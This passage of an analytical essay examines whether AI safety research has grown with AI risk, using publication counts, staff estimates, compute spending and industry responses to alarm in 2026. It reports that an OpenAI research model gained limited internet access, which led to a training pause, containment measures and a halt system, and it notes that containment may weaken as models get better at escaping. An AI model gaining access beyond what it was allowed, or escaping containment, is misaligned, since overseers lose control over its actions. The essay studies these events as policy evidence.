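In ETO's newer figures, safety articles with American authors grew 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, or 11 per cent a year, and those with Chinese authors grew 365 per cent, or 36 per cent a year. Articles on large language models grew faster, by 886 per cent worldwide, or 58 per cent a year, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Some of those articles are about safety, so this is only a rough guide to capability research. The old and new figures can't be joined into one series because ETO changed how it records authors'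 affiliations. The American share of safety articles is 30 per cent in the old figures and 21 per cent in the new ones, although the two periods have five of their six years in common.

A narrower count is much more encouraging. It covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and counted fairness and ordinary reliability separately from safety. Safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, or from 1.0 to 6.1 per cent of all accepted papers. The 2026 share, which does not yet include NeurIPS, was 8.3 per cent.

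Most of this growth came from outside the established safety field. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. In Dugoua and Gerarden's study of clean energy, existing specialists supplied most of the extra patents. Outsiders seem to move into AI safety more easily, though some newcomers may be giving a safety label to work they would have done anyway.

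The new papers are also unevenly spread across topics. Since 2019 the conferences have accepted 657 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and 457 on alignment training. They have accepted only 34 on scheming and deception, and nine on control, which aims to prevent harm from a model that may be misaligned. Interpretability could help to expose hidden goals, so that problem is less neglected than the last two figures suggest, but relatively few papers address it directly.

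Article counts also leave out much of what the leading developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal of their safety research on their own websites. Neither is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data, even though the tenth, Baidu, had only 76 in six years.

### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 shows growth of 21 per cent a year. One reader used data on capability researchers to estimate that their number grows by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If both rates are right, the number of safety researchers for each capability researcher falls by between a fifth and a third every three years.

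I wouldn't put much weight on either rate.

The estimates come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and a judgment about each organisation's output. The fitted curve assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was.

The 2025 total is probably too low as well. It assumes 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, and leaves out people who spend only some of their time on safety. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. A headcount also excludes AI agents, which now do part of the work in both kinds of research.

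### Money and computing power

Developers' budgets would be the best evidence, but the public figures are mostly about compute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, puts the figure for the first nine months of 2026 at $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic paid high prices for some of its short-term capacity, so its compute grew less than its spending.

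Anthropic's spending on safety research would have had to more than quadruple in a year to remain a constant share of this spending. At the 5 per cent share that Gan assumed in the model, it would have risen from about $220 million to $940 million. Anthropic's totals don't list safety research separately, so the actual share can't be calculated from them.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its investors' interests against those of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Trustees with no financial stake can elect most of the board. In principle, these arrangements let the company take danger into account when deciding what to spend, even when safety isn't profitable.

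Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less hopeful. He considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body. He reads the filing's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must do or lose to its rivals. By his count, the company has committed roughly $800 billion to future compute, compared with $518 billion in the leaked prospectus.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent is the best-known figure for a developer's safety compute, but it proved hard to check. In 2024, after Fortune reported that the team working on superintelligent AI had never received that much, OpenAI told US senators that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company. The pledge also applied only to compute secured by mid-2023, and was to be spread over four years. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be less than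 1 per cent of the total by 2026.

Money from outside the companies is small by comparison. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in its largest open call, or about 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for the year. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 conference safety papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears in 10, so the field depends heavily on one donor's priorities. The British government started its AI safety body in 2023 with £100 million, much of it for testing models. Nobody has spent anything close to 8.1 per cent of GDP, the average optimal level in Jones's simulations.

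| Measure | Period | Safety, growth a year | Comparison, growth a year | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO articles, broad definition | 2017–2022 | 33% | At least 15%, all AI articles | Probably rose |
| Papers at three conferences | 2022–2025 | 149% | 35%, all accepted papers | Rose from 1.0% to 6.1% |
| Full-time technical staff | 2010–2025 | 21% | 30–40%, a reader's estimate for capability staff | Fell, if the estimate is right |
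| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | 2025–2026, first nine months | Not published | 329%, all uses | Unknown |

Safety research has therefore grown, both in amount and as a share of published AI papers. Outsiders can't tell whether its share has risen or fallen inside the companies that build the most capable models, which have most of the compute.

### The alarm of 2026

Pressure on developers rose sharply in the second half of 2026. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public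 attention. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

Much of this pressure came from staff rather than customers. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so a developer whose employees are frightened may have to spend more on safety even if its sales are unaffected. Staff pressure therefore adds to the pass-through from lawsuits and lost customers. It can also harm safety work, because the people most likely to resign over safety are often the ones working on it.

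OpenAI's response to an incident that September is the easiest to trace. After one of its research models gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI describes its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

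OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews could do more than the pause, but only if they sometimes lead OpenAI to delay or cancel a model.

On 29 September, with OpenAI's training still paused, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight, including independent audits, and that the White House was considering making it binding. Mark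 Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the signing about the need for public confidence in the technology.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary gives too little credit to the independent audits, which could uncover problems a company would prefer to ignore. But the accord lets each company develop as fast as it likes, which is why Gan expects it not to slow the race.

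Amodei called for a slowdown in September, then proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

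According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the other measures only if the whole industry does. Models of AI races predict much the same, because evaluators reduce a developer's lead only slightly, while a 90-day wait could use up most of a lead of a few months.

| Response | Kind | What came before it | What makes it stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 11-day pause | Operating control | A model gained internet access | Already carried out |
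| Training without live internet access, and the halt system | Operating control | The same incident | OpenAI's own rules |
| OpenAI's safety cases and reviews | Internal audit | The incident and months of criticism | OpenAI's own rules |
| White House Accord | Audits and promises | Public alarm and White House involvement | No penalties |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Promise of an outside audit | Amodei's call for a slowdown | Anthropic's own decision |
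| Amodei's other proposals | Proposed law | Public alarm and the race between developers | Would need Congress |

### Where the research response is

None of these responses is mainly research. They may still reduce the hazard, and they came within weeks, far sooner than Popp's inventors would have responded. But containing a model doesn't make it aligned, and containment may work less well as models get better at escaping it. Under Gan's condition, the hazard stays level only if safety knowledge keeps growing, and controls alone don't provide that growth.

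In December, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team gave technical reasons: complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was working. The short horizon also suits people who think time is running out. The shift moved existing researchers to different problems, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic hired more.

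Any increase in research after July would not show up in the conference data, because authors had submitted the papers for all three 2026 conferences by the spring, before the employees' letter and the resignations. Staff surveys and grant reports will also take time to reflect an increase. The lack of a visible surge by December is therefore weak evidence that no surge is coming.

Commercial success in AI may fund safety research through company owners' donations, a route that has little to do with alarm about risk. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and Nolan reports that the company hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion. If even a small part of the pledged wealth went to safety research, it could exceed everything philanthropists have spent on it so far. The research would not need to be profitable to receive this money, but the amount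 would depend on stock prices and on what the founders chose to support.

### Moves in the other direction

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. Anthropic replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports. It later met one of those goals, on finding jailbreaks, ahead of schedule.

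Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic had its binding commitment when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and dropped it at $380 billion. According to the argument about judgment-proof firms, a company with more to lose should be more careful. Gan's contest implies the opposite, because a company loses more by falling behind when the prize is more valuable. The dates fit Gan's explanation better, but competitors had also become stronger by then, and a single decision isn't enough to separate the two effects.

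Anthropic also kept launching products while calling for a slowdown. Nolan notes that it released a more powerful Opus model the week before the White House meeting. Kaplan's argument would justify this too. The problem is that any developer can use that argument at any level of danger, as long as one serious rival refuses to stop.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

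The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets, and outside evaluators can't do much without candid contacts inside it. The three researchers said the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If so, the harm extends well beyond the three of them, because accidents and resignations prompt a response only when people feel free to report what went wrong.

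### What caused what

The link between the internet incident and OpenAI's new containment is fairly convincing, because OpenAI responded quickly and its remedy matched the fault. Scanner manufacturers responded similarly to the radiation scare. OpenAI's response also fits the doubters' account, in which developers fix failures they can see.

The accord is much harder to attribute. It followed the letter, the resignations and weeks of alarming news, but governments and companies seldom arrange such an agreement in a few days. Both also had political reasons to be seen acting before the November elections. The timing alone can't show whether rising danger, public opinion or the threat of stricter laws mattered most.

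Politics probably explains more of the earlier promises, including the 2025 risk-management plans that Bengio and colleagues counted. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish such plans by February 2025, and European rules for general-purpose AI took effect that August. Companies would have published many of these plans even if no AI system had misbehaved.

It is tempting to get an elasticity from the longer series. In 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate they grew 35-fold between 2022 and 2025. Dividing the logarithm of growth in safety research by the logarithm of 35 gives:

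| Measure of safety research, 2022 to 2025 | Growth | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at three conferences | 15.5 times | 0.77 |
| Safety's share of those papers | 6.3 times | 0.52 |
| Full-time technical researchers | 2 times | 0.19 |

These figures span most of the range from the energy studies, but they measure something different, because task length isn't the harm a developer expects to bear. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also brought money, students and publicity into every part of AI, so some of the growth in safety work would have happened even if the new models had been harmless.

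### What a real estimate would need

A proper estimate needs developers that face different pressure at the same time, as carmakers did when fuel prices rose in one country but not another. Suppose new liability rules double one developer's expected losses and leave a rival's unchanged. Over the next two years the first increases its safety staff from 100 to 160, and the rival from 100 to 125. The rival's growth stands in for everything else that happened in those years, so:

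elasticity = ln(1.60 / 1.25) / ln(2) = 0.36

Regulation could create such differences. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its strictest duties on developers that exceed a training-compute threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Economists could compare companies on either side of those limits, as Calel and Dechezleprêtre did with the size limit in the European carbon market. Insurance premiums could also measure the pressure on developers if insurers set them according to each developer's risk. Discounts given simply for doing more safety research would confuse cause and effect.

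The other half of the calculation requires quarterly staff and compute figures from each developer, using a fixed definition of safety research. Otherwise a company could report twice as much safety research just by renaming a team. The figures should also separate research from containment and routine testing, and record work by AI agents as well as people.

Even perfect data would come from very few companies. Perhaps half a dozen developers build the most capable models, whereas Calel and Dechezleprêtre had thousands of regulated firms to compare. If a new rule applied to only one of six developers and had no effect, that developer would still have a one-in-six chance of increasing its safety research the most. Several rules or incidents that affected different developers at different times would make the evidence stronger. The auditors promised by the White House Accord could start collecting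 the figures now to establish a baseline before the next rule or incident.
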